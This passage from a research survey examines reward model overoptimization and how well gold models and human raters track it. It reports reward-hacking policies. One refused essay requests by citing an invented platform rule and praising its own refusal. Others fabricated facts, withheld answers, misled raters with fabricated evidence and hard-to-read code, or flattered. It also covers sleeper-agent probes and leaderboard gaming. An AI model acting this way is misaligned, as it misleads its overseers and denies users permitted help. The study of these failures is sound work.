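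"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" reports experiments on models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarize Reddit posts. The experiments used three algorithms that train a policy on preference data without a separate reward model, and seven strengths of the constraint that keeps the policy near its starting point. The measure of quality was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset, rather than a gold score. This rate rose and then fell as the policies moved further from their starting points. With loose constraints, it often peaked after only a quarter of a pass through the data.

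The reinforcement learning law fitted these results well, with half the error of a curve quadratic in KL. But a curve quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well, so the study supports the rise and fall more strongly than either formula. Model size also mattered more than in the original experiment. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest barely did so under one of the algorithms. This may be because the policy in direct alignment also serves as the reward model.

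### Gold models in 2025 and 2026

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes overoptimization as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes. Results from recent experiments are more varied. Some of these experiments still use a larger reward model as the gold standard. Others use a general-purpose language model with grading instructions, as in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) and *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

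| Study | Gold model | Proxy | Gold score under heavy optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Reward model built on Llama 3 8B | Reward models of 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters | Fell with most existing methods |
| Wolf and colleagues | AlpacaFarm reward model, 7 billion parameters | Reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters | Fell steeply in the first round, much less in later ones |
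| Liu and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI | Qwen3 judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters | Fell with judges that scored at once, rose with some that reasoned first |
| Yang and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o mini | Fell |
| Wang and colleagues | Average of two Skywork-Reward-V2 models, 8 billion parameters each | Reward models of 1 to 2 billion parameters | Levelled off |

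Yang and colleagues trained policies on medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o mini, the proxy judge, checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it marked as satisfied. Every 20 training steps, the proxy judge and the gold judge both graded answers to a separate set of questions. On the medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72 per cent. On the scientific questions, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak.

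The proxy in this study did not learn from the gold judge, so training could not have passed the judge's errors on to it. The researchers still do not interpret the size of the gap between the two scores, because a constant bias in either judge would change it. Such a bias could not make one curve fall while the other rises, but they acknowledge that a gold judge whose errors changed along with the policy could. To address this, they examined the answers and found increasingly uniform, template-like text.

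Wang and colleagues saw no such fall under an ordinary KL penalty. The gold score stopped improving while the proxy score kept rising, and by the end of training 41 to 66 per cent of the proxy's gain was not matched in the gold score. They attribute the absence of a fall to the penalty, and in an exploratory run with a weaker one the gold score did decline slightly. This fits the earlier finding that a penalty works like early stopping. More data again helped. Raising the number of training comparisons from 5,000 to 80,000 cut the unmatched share of the gain under best-of-64 sampling from 42 to 17 per cent.

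Policies could behave badly even when their gold score stayed level. The researchers used two proxies that each agreed with the gold model on 79.8 per cent of test comparisons. Policies trained against one proxy invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in at least 97 per cent of tests. Policies trained against the other left 67 or 98 per cent of plain factual questions unanswered, depending on the starting model, and typically explained how to look up the answer instead. A proxy's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which bad habits a policy will learn from it.

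The most troubling result comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained small judges on gpt-oss-120b's scores and then trained policies against those judges. When the judges gave a score immediately, the gold score rose and then fell, as in the original experiment. Larger judges only delayed the fall, and a KL penalty did not prevent it. They also trained other judges to reason in writing before scoring, by imitating the gold model's reasoning. When policies trained against these judges, the gold score kept rising and ended very high.

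Although this was a success by the usual standard, one of the policies, based on Llama 3.1 8B, had stopped doing what users asked. Given a request for a short essay, it refused, quoted a made-up platform rule against such essays, and added a note praising the refusal as correct. The gold model scored such responses highly even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. The policy also beat a baseline model about 90 per cent of the time in the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

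The original experiment did not find this adversarial effect, although its 6-billion-parameter policy was only slightly smaller than this one. The result also shows how a shared error can hide a failure. With reasoning judges that had not imitated the gold model's reasoning, the gold score fell in the familiar way, which at least revealed that something was wrong. Overall agreement with the gold model does not explain the difference. An imitating judge scored 89.3 out of 100 for agreement, while a judge that scored responses immediately, using written criteria, reached 89.7 and still produced the fall. Liu and colleagues discovered the trick by reading the policy's responses. They checked more than 100 and found it in all of them.

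## How gold reward model results compare with human labels

Gold models make overoptimization easy to measure, but gold scores are informative only if human judgments would follow a similar curve. A few experiments have collected both gold scores and human judgments, or at least had people rate the policies' outputs. The earliest came two years before the study by Gao and colleagues and used no gold model.

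### Overoptimized summaries and real raters

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarize Reddit posts, using a reward model learned from human comparisons. To test how far they could optimize against the reward model, they trained a series of policies on an early version of it, each with a different KL penalty. Labelers then compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, labelers liked them less and less while the reward model's predicted preference stayed high, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences.

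So the rise and fall is not an artefact of gold models. At equal average reward, labelers in the same experiments judged summaries from best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning to be about equally good, although reinforcement learning had moved the policy further from its starting point. This supports a more specific finding by Gao and colleagues.

Stiennon and colleagues also used best-of-n sampling, with up to 2,048 samples, to optimize ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference. Human preference peaked sooner and at a much lower level than it did when they optimized the reward models. This fits the later finding that better proxies allow more optimization before quality falls. But the researchers did not fit a formula to the human judgments, so their results support the general shape of the curve but not the specific formula in either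 of the two laws.

### AlpacaFarm

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) made the most complete comparison in *AlpacaFarm*. They built a simulator that uses language models in place of human annotators, then trained models with the same methods once on simulated preferences and once on human ones.

The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an open-weight model, on 10,000 demonstrations. They then used the fine-tuned model to generate pairs of responses to another 10,000 instructions. In the human version, crowdworkers picked the better response in each pair. In the simulated version, the choices came from 13 judges, made by giving different prompts to GPT-4, ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model. The researchers reversed a quarter of these simulated choices at random to imitate the inconsistency of human labels. Simulated labels cost about a fiftieth as much as human ones.

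The trained models answered 805 test instructions. People scored the models trained on human feedback, and the simulated pool, now without the random reversals, scored the models trained on simulated feedback. A model's win rate is how often the judges preferred its answer to one from Davinci003, an OpenAI model.

| System | Simulated win rate (%) | Human win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 46.8 | 55.1 |
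| Best-of-1024 sampling | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration (imitating best-of-n outputs) | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Fine-tuning on 52,000 demonstrations | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 demonstrations (starting point) | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Imitating the preferred response in each pair | 36.6 | 37.9 |

The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 would mean identical order. That figure includes models the researchers had not trained, such as GPT-4 and the original LLaMA 7B. These models differ so much in quality that almost any judge would rank them correctly. Without them, the correlation was 0.94.

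Even the 0.94 figure depends on only six systems, two of which learned from demonstrations alone. The other four were trained on both kinds of preference. The human and simulated rankings of those four were identical, which would happen by chance one time in 24. Before any person judged the methods, the researchers also dropped two others that had done badly in simulation, so the comparison could not show whether the simulator had wrongly rejected a good method.

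Effect sizes carried over less well than the ranking of methods. Reinforcement learning raised the win rate over the starting point by about 10 points in simulation and 11 with people. But expert iteration raised it by 5 points in simulation and only 1 with people, and imitating preferred responses made no difference in simulation but lowered it by 6 points with people. Each win rate had a standard error of a little under 2 points. Training settings did not carry over. The researchers settled on a KL penalty ten times as strong for human preferences as for simulated ones.

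### A judge that missed the fall

Dubois and colleagues also tried a simpler simulator, GPT-4 with a single fixed prompt. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators 65 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for another person, so by the usual standard it was about as good as a human annotator.

GPT-4's results did not match the human results under optimization. With human labels and human scoring, win rates rose and then fell as optimization increased. When GPT-4 supplied both the labels and the scores, win rates kept rising. Best-of-1024 sampling also looked much better than reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning did better with human labels and scoring. A developer who relied on GPT-4 would have kept adding samples, but people gave best-of-16 sampling a win rate of 51 per cent and best-of-1024 50.7 per cent, so drawing 64 times as many samples did not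 help.

The noisy pool of 13 judges reproduced the human curve mostly because some labels were randomly reversed. Without the reversals, the pool produced no fall. The researchers tested several rates of reversal and chose 25 per cent because it was the lowest that produced overoptimization, so the match with people was partly built in and is not an independent prediction. Noise can't be the only cause of overoptimization, because Gao and colleagues found it with perfectly consistent labels. Their proxies were all smaller than the gold model, whereas the proxy in AlpacaFarm had 7 billion parameters and may have learned GPT-4's preferences more completely.

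A direct test of transfer gave a less intuitive result. People judged policies that had learned from different sources:

| Source of the training labels | Human win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 44 |
| Noisy pool of 13 simulated judges | 43 |
| Single GPT-4 judge | 50 |
| People | 55 |

Training with the noisy simulator, which had the realistic curve, produced a policy no better than the starting point. Training with the consistent judge, which did not reveal overoptimization, produced a clearly better one. Randomly reversing labels damages the reward model, which makes the curve look more like the one from human labels but also makes the labels worse for training. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend the noisy simulator for comparing methods and a consistent judge for training a model that people will use.

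This evidence comes from short, simple instructions and a single base model. It also depends on a judge much more capable than the model under study, and developers of the most capable models will not have such a judge. It covers these prompted judges, not the AlpacaFarm reward model that Coste and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues later used as their gold reward model.

### Why agreement on single judgments is not enough

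An agreement rate does not distinguish random disagreement from consistent disagreement. Dubois and colleagues measured the two separately. For random disagreement, they compared one annotation with the majority of several others from the same source. Human annotations differed from that majority 35 per cent of the time, and the single GPT-4 judge's annotations differed 10 per cent of the time. For consistent disagreement, they compared majorities from different sources, and the majority verdict of one of their best GPT-4 judges differed from the human majority on 33 per cent of pairs.

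So people and GPT-4 disagree with the human majority about equally often, but individual people's judgments vary, while GPT-4's preferences consistently differ from the majority's. A reward model can learn a consistent preference very accurately, so if GPT-4 also scores the policy, optimization exposes little error. In terms of the earlier worked example, the noise N is small and the bias B is large, so the experiment detects only a small share of the real loss.

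Agreement is also an average over ordinary responses, while optimization selects unusual ones. Suppose 1 response in 200 contains a trick that people dislike but a judge rates above everything else. Only about 1 per cent of random pairs include such a response, so the trick lowers the judge's agreement with people by at most one percentage point. The chance that at least one response contains the trick is 8 per cent among 16 samples and over 99 per cent among 1,024, so best-of-1024 sampling will almost always select a response that contains it.

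The summarization experiments contain a mild real example. On news articles, the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with labelers 66.5 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as labelers agreed with one another. Yet when given a Reddit post's title and the same title written twice, it scored the repeated version higher about 42 per cent of the time. It also undervalued edits that shortened a summary. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76 per cent of the time, while the reward model scored it higher 66 per cent of the time. When the improvement made the summary longer, both figures were about 89 per cent.

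Agreement can also decline as the policy changes. ROUGE matched labelers' choices about 57 per cent of the time on summaries from a model trained only to imitate examples, but about 50 per cent, no better than chance, on summaries from a model trained with human feedback. The reward models matched labelers' choices on 62 per cent of the later summaries, which was also lower than on the earlier ones.

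Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones, so a held-out test reveals the problem. In overoptimization, the policy does improve on the measured task, but the measure is flawed. Average scores can hide this flaw. Wolf and colleagues point out that the standard comparison of average proxy and gold scores misses disagreements on the highest-scoring responses, which influence training most. They compare the full score distributions instead, but still use a gold model as the reference.

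### Does accuracy predict the quality of the policy?

The agreement rate that developers use to check a reward model is known as its accuracy. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested whether accuracy predicts how good the resulting policy will be. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter base, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Every model took a turn as the gold model while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair they calculated how much of the possible improvement the policy had achieved:

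share of gain = (gold score after optimizing the proxy − starting gold score) / (gold score after optimizing the gold model − starting gold score)

A share of 1 means that training on the proxy worked as well as training on the gold model. Across the pairs, the rank correlation between the proxy's accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. More accurate reward models tended to produce better policies, but two models of similar accuracy could produce policies of very different quality.

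The correlation also depended on the test questions. Accuracy on mathematics problems correlated with mathematics results at 0.61 under best-of-n sampling, but only at about 0.15 under reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, the most informative test pairs compared a response near the top of the gold model's ranking with one from the middle. This supports the view that mistakes about high-scoring responses do the most damage. Accuracy was also a better predictor when there were more responses per question, even if the total number of labels stayed the same.

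None of these figures involves human judgments of the policies. The ten reward models also shared a base and differed mainly in how many of their labels the researchers had reversed. People probably differ from a reward model in more systematic ways, so accuracy might predict human judgments less well than it predicts gold scores.

### Checks that use a second model

Some researchers have tried to get closer to human judgment by adding a different model as a judge. Dai and colleagues did this to test behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), their method for keeping a policy away from words that are very unlikely given the reward model's training data. In what they call a non-synthetic setting, they trained a reward model on a public preference dataset instead of a gold model's labels. They then trained policies in three ways: with ordinary reinforcement learning, with the lowest score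 from an ensemble, and with BSPO. They used GPT-4o to compare the policies' responses after 79 and 158 training steps.

| Method | Win rate against the starting model at step 79 (%) | At step 158 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 50.8 | 46.8 |
| Lowest score of an ensemble | 53.2 | 51.8 |
| BSPO | 57.5 | 61.5 |

The proxy score rose throughout for all three methods, but quality again fell under ordinary reinforcement learning. The paper calls this decline severe, though the later policy still won 47 per cent of direct comparisons with the earlier one. Two checkpoints also cannot show where quality peaked. The paper describes the results as human evaluation, but GPT-4o made every comparison. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that human preferences vary more than a model's and that the method needs further testing in real settings. The difference in variability is a serious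 limitation because, in the AlpacaFarm results, a judge's consistency hid the fall in quality.

A second judge can show which conclusions depend on the choice of gold model. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) compared ways to spread a labelling budget over three rounds of training. A reward model called PairRM supplied the labels and the gold scores, and GPT-4 evaluated the results separately. Spending most of the budget in the last round was the worst option under both judges. Equal spending did slightly better than spending early under PairRM, with win rates of 19.6 and 19.4 per cent, but slightly worse under GPT-4, with 13.1 and 13.5 per cent. The researchers would have called a policy "hacked" if its PairRM score had risen while its GPT-4 score fell. They note that PairRM would then have diverged from real human preferences, though it would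 still count as the truth within the experiment.

### Flaws in the gold models themselves

Recent tests of reward models suggest that such divergence is a realistic concern. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,203 pairs, each containing a good answer and a deliberately flawed one. About two thirds concern law, policy and compliance. For these, two attorneys wrote or revised the good answers, GPT-5 mini rewrote each one to include a flaw while keeping its length and structure, and law students reviewed the results.

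Eight open reward models chose the good answer over the flawed one between 67.5 and 84.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Every model had at least one weak area, and some did worse than chance on particular flaws. For example, one model chose the good answer only 21 per cent of the time when the flawed one left out necessary caveats. Larger models were not reliably better. One with 20 billion parameters scored 79.9 per cent, while one with 3 billion scored 82.8.

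Two of the eight models are smaller versions of the Skywork-Reward-V2 models that Wang and colleagues used for their gold score. These two scored 67.5 and 82.8 per cent on the benchmark, though it did not test any of the eight as gold models. If a gold model favors answers without caveats, a policy that learns to drop caveats will appear to improve.

The flaws also seem to be consistent tendencies rather than random noise. The researchers used a few examples to find directions in each model's internal representation that corresponded to particular flaws. Removing those directions from the final scoring step raised the preference for good answers by an average of 21 percentage points on the targeted flaws. A proxy can inherit such tendencies from its gold model, and the tendencies can be very simple. For example, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model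 that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

### The missing human curve

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have fitted an overoptimization curve to human labels. Dai and colleagues say that nearly all earlier work uses synthetic settings because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to track a policy during training. The evidence from people therefore supports the finding that quality rises and then falls during optimization and, to a lesser extent, the ranking of methods. The two laws and their coefficients are still based on gold scores.

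AlpacaFarm's prices suggest what a human curve would cost. Its researchers paid $242 for crowdworkers to compare 805 pairs of answers, which gave a win rate with a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. Detecting a fall of 2 percentage points between two checkpoints would take about 5,000 comparisons for each, or roughly $1,500 per checkpoint. A curve with 20 checkpoints would cost about $30,000 for one proxy and one optimization method. Testing how the coefficients change with proxy size would require a separate curve for each size.

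## Human raters as the final judge

Fitting a curve to human labels means treating those labels as the truth. Whether researchers can do that safely depends on what the raters are judging. If they are judging which of two summaries people would rather read, people's preferences are the answer, and raters can go wrong only by being careless, inconsistent or unrepresentative. But whether a program works does not depend on anyone's opinion, so a rater's verdict on it is only an estimate.

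Many evaluations mix matters of preference and matters of fact. Someone who compares two answers to a medical question may prefer one because it is easier to read and because it looks more accurate. Their opinion settles whether the answer is easier to read, but not whether it is more accurate.

Using held-out raters guards against a policy that has learned the quirks of particular labelers, but not against mistakes that most people make.

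### How approval relates to correctness

Suppose that a share c of a model's outputs is correct. Raters approve a share s of the correct outputs and a share f of the wrong ones. The second share, f, is their false positive rate. Then:

approval = c × s + (1 − c) × f

If s is 80 per cent and f is 40 per cent, a model that is right half the time gets 60 per cent approval, and a model that is right 60 per cent of the time gets 64. The raters rank the two models correctly but shrink a difference of 10 points to 4. An experimenter who knows both rates can undo the distortion:

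c = (approval − f) / (s − f)

This correction fails if training changes the rates. Suppose a model is still right half the time, but its wrong answers have become more convincing, raising f to 65 per cent. Approval rises to 72.5 per cent. An experimenter who applied the old rates would conclude that the model is right 81 per cent of the time. Approval can therefore stand in for correctness only if both rates stay about the same across models, or if researchers measure them again for each model.

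### An experiment on misled raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training from human feedback (RLHF) changes these rates. (This is a different team from the Wen and colleagues who studied reward model accuracy.) Training raises the reward by design. They measured reward, human approval and correctness separately to see whether approval would rise with the reward even if correctness did not.

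One task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers kept only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one for each question, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. Three to five readers without a time limit had settled each correct answer, so the answer key also comes from people. This task therefore compares hurried human judgment with unhurried human judgment. The other task came from APPS, a collection of difficult programming problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

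The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models against three rewards. For QuALITY, one reward model learned from people's evaluations of answers and arguments, and another from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots. For APPS, there were too few human evaluations to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

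They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience to judge outputs from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts, and neither knew which model had produced an output.

| Set-up | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after (%) | False positive rate, before and after (%) |
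|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward from evaluations of answers | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| QuALITY, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| APPS, reward for passing two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups. In each set-up, the false positive rates come from roughly 100 questions that both models got wrong, so each rate has a standard error of about 5 points, and increases of 18 to 24 points are unlikely to be chance. The evaluators did not become lazier either, since readers used their full three minutes for both models and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

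The readers were poor judges even before any reinforcement learning, with an error rate above 40 per cent when guessing between two options would give 50 per cent. Reading a whole passage at an ordinary pace would take about 15 minutes, but they had only three, so they could only search for supporting lines.

After training, the models defended wrong answers more consistently, using fabricated statistics or selected quotations that looked relevant. Their programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators look for first. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's more readable attempt at the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of them.

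As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on true correctness. These models gave more correct answers, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the wrong answers convincing.

The researchers also tried to detect the wrong outputs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Other researchers had reached an AUROC of 99.3 per cent with a probe on a sleeper agent, a model with a deliberately planted trigger for bad behaviour. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case higher than a random good one, so guessing gets 50 per cent. On the newly trained models, even a modified version of the probe did about as well as guessing. Wen and colleagues concluded that deliberately planted deception is a poor benchmark for methods meant to catch unintended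 deception.

### The re-examination

That conclusion assumes that the misleading behaviour arose from ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute this. When they ran the experiment's code, planning to build on it, their trained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98 per cent of questions. Even the published starting model chose B 88.5 per cent of the time.

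The code suggested why. During the policy's training, neither QuALITY reward model received the passage, only the question, the two options and the policy's response. The policy received only the opening, about a tenth of the average passage. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether these shortened passages still contained enough information to determine the answer, and it classified 88.6 per cent of the training examples as insufficient. So the policy usually had to guess, and the reward model could not tell right guesses from wrong ones, which left it little to reward except persuasive argument.

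The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that confused evaluators.

Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the three set-ups, in which the reward model was trained on Arena votes. They first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose and accuracy slipped. Then they gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. This required the newer Llama 3.1 8B, because Llama 2 could not process texts that long. They also told the policy to reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52 to about 50.

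Chandna and colleagues attribute the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy fell, entirely to the missing information, but a third run does not support this. It combined the new model and prompts with the old shortened and missing passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the pattern did not recur. This shows that the policy needed the passage to learn to answer correctly, but the original decline in accuracy must have depended partly on the older model, the prompts or random variation. The new prompts also described a system for marking whether quotations matched the passage word for word, which would make fabricated evidence easier to penalize.

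Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, which is the larger gap. In the notation above, they measured c but not f. Their corrected policy still got 28 per cent of questions wrong, and nobody knows whether people would find those wrong answers more convincing than the starting model's. They argue that a policy has to exploit the reward model before it can exploit people, which makes a large effect less likely but does not rule it out.

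### The reply and what survives

The original team replied in December 2025, alongside an earlier version of the re-examination. They said the reward models' flaws were part of the design, because real supervisors have no time to check every answer against a long text. They still considered the deception unintended, because they had not used prompts, training examples or rewards to tell the models to deceive people. They also pointed out that popular training software often cuts off long inputs. They now described the work as a model organism.

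The paper presented its method as standard and contrasted it with studies that induce deception on purpose. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions the missing passages. An appendix table does list the reward model's inputs without a passage. But it also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, although the policy saw part of it, so few readers would have spotted the problem there.

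The defence that the reward model stands in for hurried supervisors is only partly convincing. The evaluators in the human study had three minutes with the passage, while the reward model had no access to it. A reward that simulated those evaluators would have penalised at least the mistakes that a quick search of the passage exposes.

The experiment still shows that a policy trained only to satisfy a flawed reward can become better at fooling people. Those people had not supplied its training data, could consult the passage and earned more for being right. The re-examination does not challenge their judgments. But the experiment can't show that ordinary training has this effect by default, and its numbers don't estimate how large the effect would be there. Chandna and colleagues think the flaws probably inflated those numbers.

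The programming result is more reliable. Most problem descriptions were complete, and in the December 2025 version Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if the flaws explained most of that effect. But the reward was a rule that imitated how evaluators check programs, so it shared an error with them by design. The experiment shows what happens if a developer's reward misses the same mistakes as the raters, but not how often real reward models do.

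Chandna and colleagues also agree that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in deployed systems trained on users' ratings. The best-known case is the overly flattering GPT-4o update of 2025. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after an assistant was trained from feedback, more than 80 per cent of its responses received the evaluator's top rating, but misleading language also became more common. On political questions, for example, vague "weasel words" rose by about 10 points. These figures don't measure whether anyone believed something false.

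The probe result must be narrowed in the same way. It still shows that a detector can be nearly perfect on one model with a planted flaw and useless on another model that produces bad outputs. But because the second model also came from an unusual set-up, the result doesn't show that detectors fail on deception that arises naturally. There is also a simpler explanation for the failure, since a probe can only find information present in the model's activations. A sleeper agent's activations reflect whether its trigger is present, but when a model writes a faulty program by mistake, its activations may contain no trace of the fault. In that case the probe failed to detect an error rather than deception.

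### Agreement, time and expertise

Researchers often defend human ratings by showing that raters agree with one another. The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues shows why this is not enough. Evaluators' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with true correctness. If the evaluators had differed from the truth only through independent random mistakes, the first figure would be the square of the second:

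correlation between two raters = (correlation of a rater with the truth)²

A correlation of 0.49 with the truth would then produce agreement of only 0.24. The observed agreement was 0.63, so the evaluators must have been responding to something else in common, such as whether a program passed a few easy tests. The reward based on two easy tests predicted their verdicts better than correctness did, with a correlation of 0.59.

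Agreement between users and experts is also moderate. *Search Arena* (2025) collected over 12,000 votes on AI systems that search the web, and three experts judged 100 of the comparisons. Excluding ties, they agreed with the users 68 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random voting. Annotators in AlpacaFarm agreed with each other at a similar rate, 66 per cent. *Search Arena* uses the expert check only to show that users were not voting at random, and does not treat the preferred answer as the correct one.

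Some people vote without reading the answers. *RSI Arena* (2026), which collected votes at a conference and online, counted a vote only if the voter had enough time to read both answers. This and other checks removed nearly a quarter of the votes, leaving 1,291 of 1,685. Yet voters had passed 100 of 102 attention checks, in which one answer was off-topic. People can spot an off-topic answer at a glance, so passing such a check is weak evidence that someone would catch a subtle error.

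Direct comparisons of quick ratings with slow checks are rare and small. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) fact-checked 50 conversations from a study of people's preferences. Most were about recommendations, feelings or opinions, for which a fact-check would settle little. Only 12 responses contained factual claims, and 9 of those had at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book title by a real author. In two cases the user had picked the option with the most mistakes, but another user, an expert on Italian comics, questioned the model until it made something up. The sample is too small to estimate a false positive rate, but the rate seems to depend on what the rater already knows.

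The QuALITY experiment did not vary evaluators' time or expertise, so it remains unclear how much of the error would disappear if they had an hour instead of three minutes. Wen and colleagues say that both factors need study. More time should help most when the evidence is available and evaluators only need time to read it, and less when they lack the knowledge to recognize an error.

### Length, formatting and confidence

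Raters also respond to how an answer looks and sounds. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. This is a bias when ratings are meant to measure accuracy. But if the aim is to find out what people like, a preference for long answers may be part of the ground truth, although a less hurried reader might not share it.

Votes alone cannot show whether an answer's style misled voters or was a genuine sign of quality. For example, a list may win votes by making a disorganized answer look organized, or because the answer really is well organized. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models, taken from Compar:IA, a comparison site backed by the French government. It discusses earlier research in which adjusting the Arena ranking for length and formatting changed the ranking, but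 the researchers could not tell which explanation applied. Length and formatting also occur together, since longer answers tend to contain more lists and bold text.

*What Wins a Vote?* compares adjusted rankings with independent measures of capability instead of assuming that adjustment brings the two closer. This is the right kind of test for a claim about capability but is irrelevant to a claim about preference, because an adjusted ranking measures something other than what voters were asked to judge.

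### Preference leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, later LMArena and now Arena, is the largest experiment in treating human preference as the final judge. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how it works. A visitor writes a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It then computes a single score for each chatbot from the votes, using a Bradley–Terry model, the formula that reward models use.

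In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that developers could exploit this process. They examined 2 million comparisons involving 243 models and found that a few large companies had tested many private versions and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 in the weeks before releasing its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

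Choosing the best of several private versions is best-of-n sampling with whole models in place of responses. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average, by chance. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Their simulations suggested gains of 50 to 100 points from testing 10 or 20 versions.

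LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the simulated gains depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differed. In its own analysis, the effect was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and shrank towards zero as new votes arrived. It also noted that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. That is correct, but it also means small differences in rank carry little information.

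New votes correct for luck, which is the noise N in the earlier worked example, but they leave the bias B. If a developer chooses the version with the most appealing tone, new voters will like it too. LMArena has said it is good when testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences". That is right if preference defines the truth, but if the leaderboard is supposed to show which model is more accurate or capable, optimizing for preferences this way is overoptimization.

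Llama 4 is a practical example of the difference. LMArena described one of Meta's entries as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It said that Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the publicly available version to the site. Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers may still test several versions privately, but a newly released model's score stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

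Singh and colleagues also tested whether training on Arena data improves a model's general ability. They fine-tuned three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on mixes containing 0, 30 or 70 per cent Arena data. As that share increased, the win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, rose from 23.5 to 42.7 and then 49.9 per cent. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, were 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 per cent, so the gain did not extend to factual knowledge.

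LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses a language model as its judge, so its results are not evidence about human votes. Singh and colleagues had cited a 98.6 per cent correlation between ArenaHard and the Arena ranking, but, as with surrogate endpoints, that correlation may not hold for a model trained on Arena data. The experiment shows that a model can improve on one measure without improving on another, but not how many places such a model would gain on the real leaderboard.

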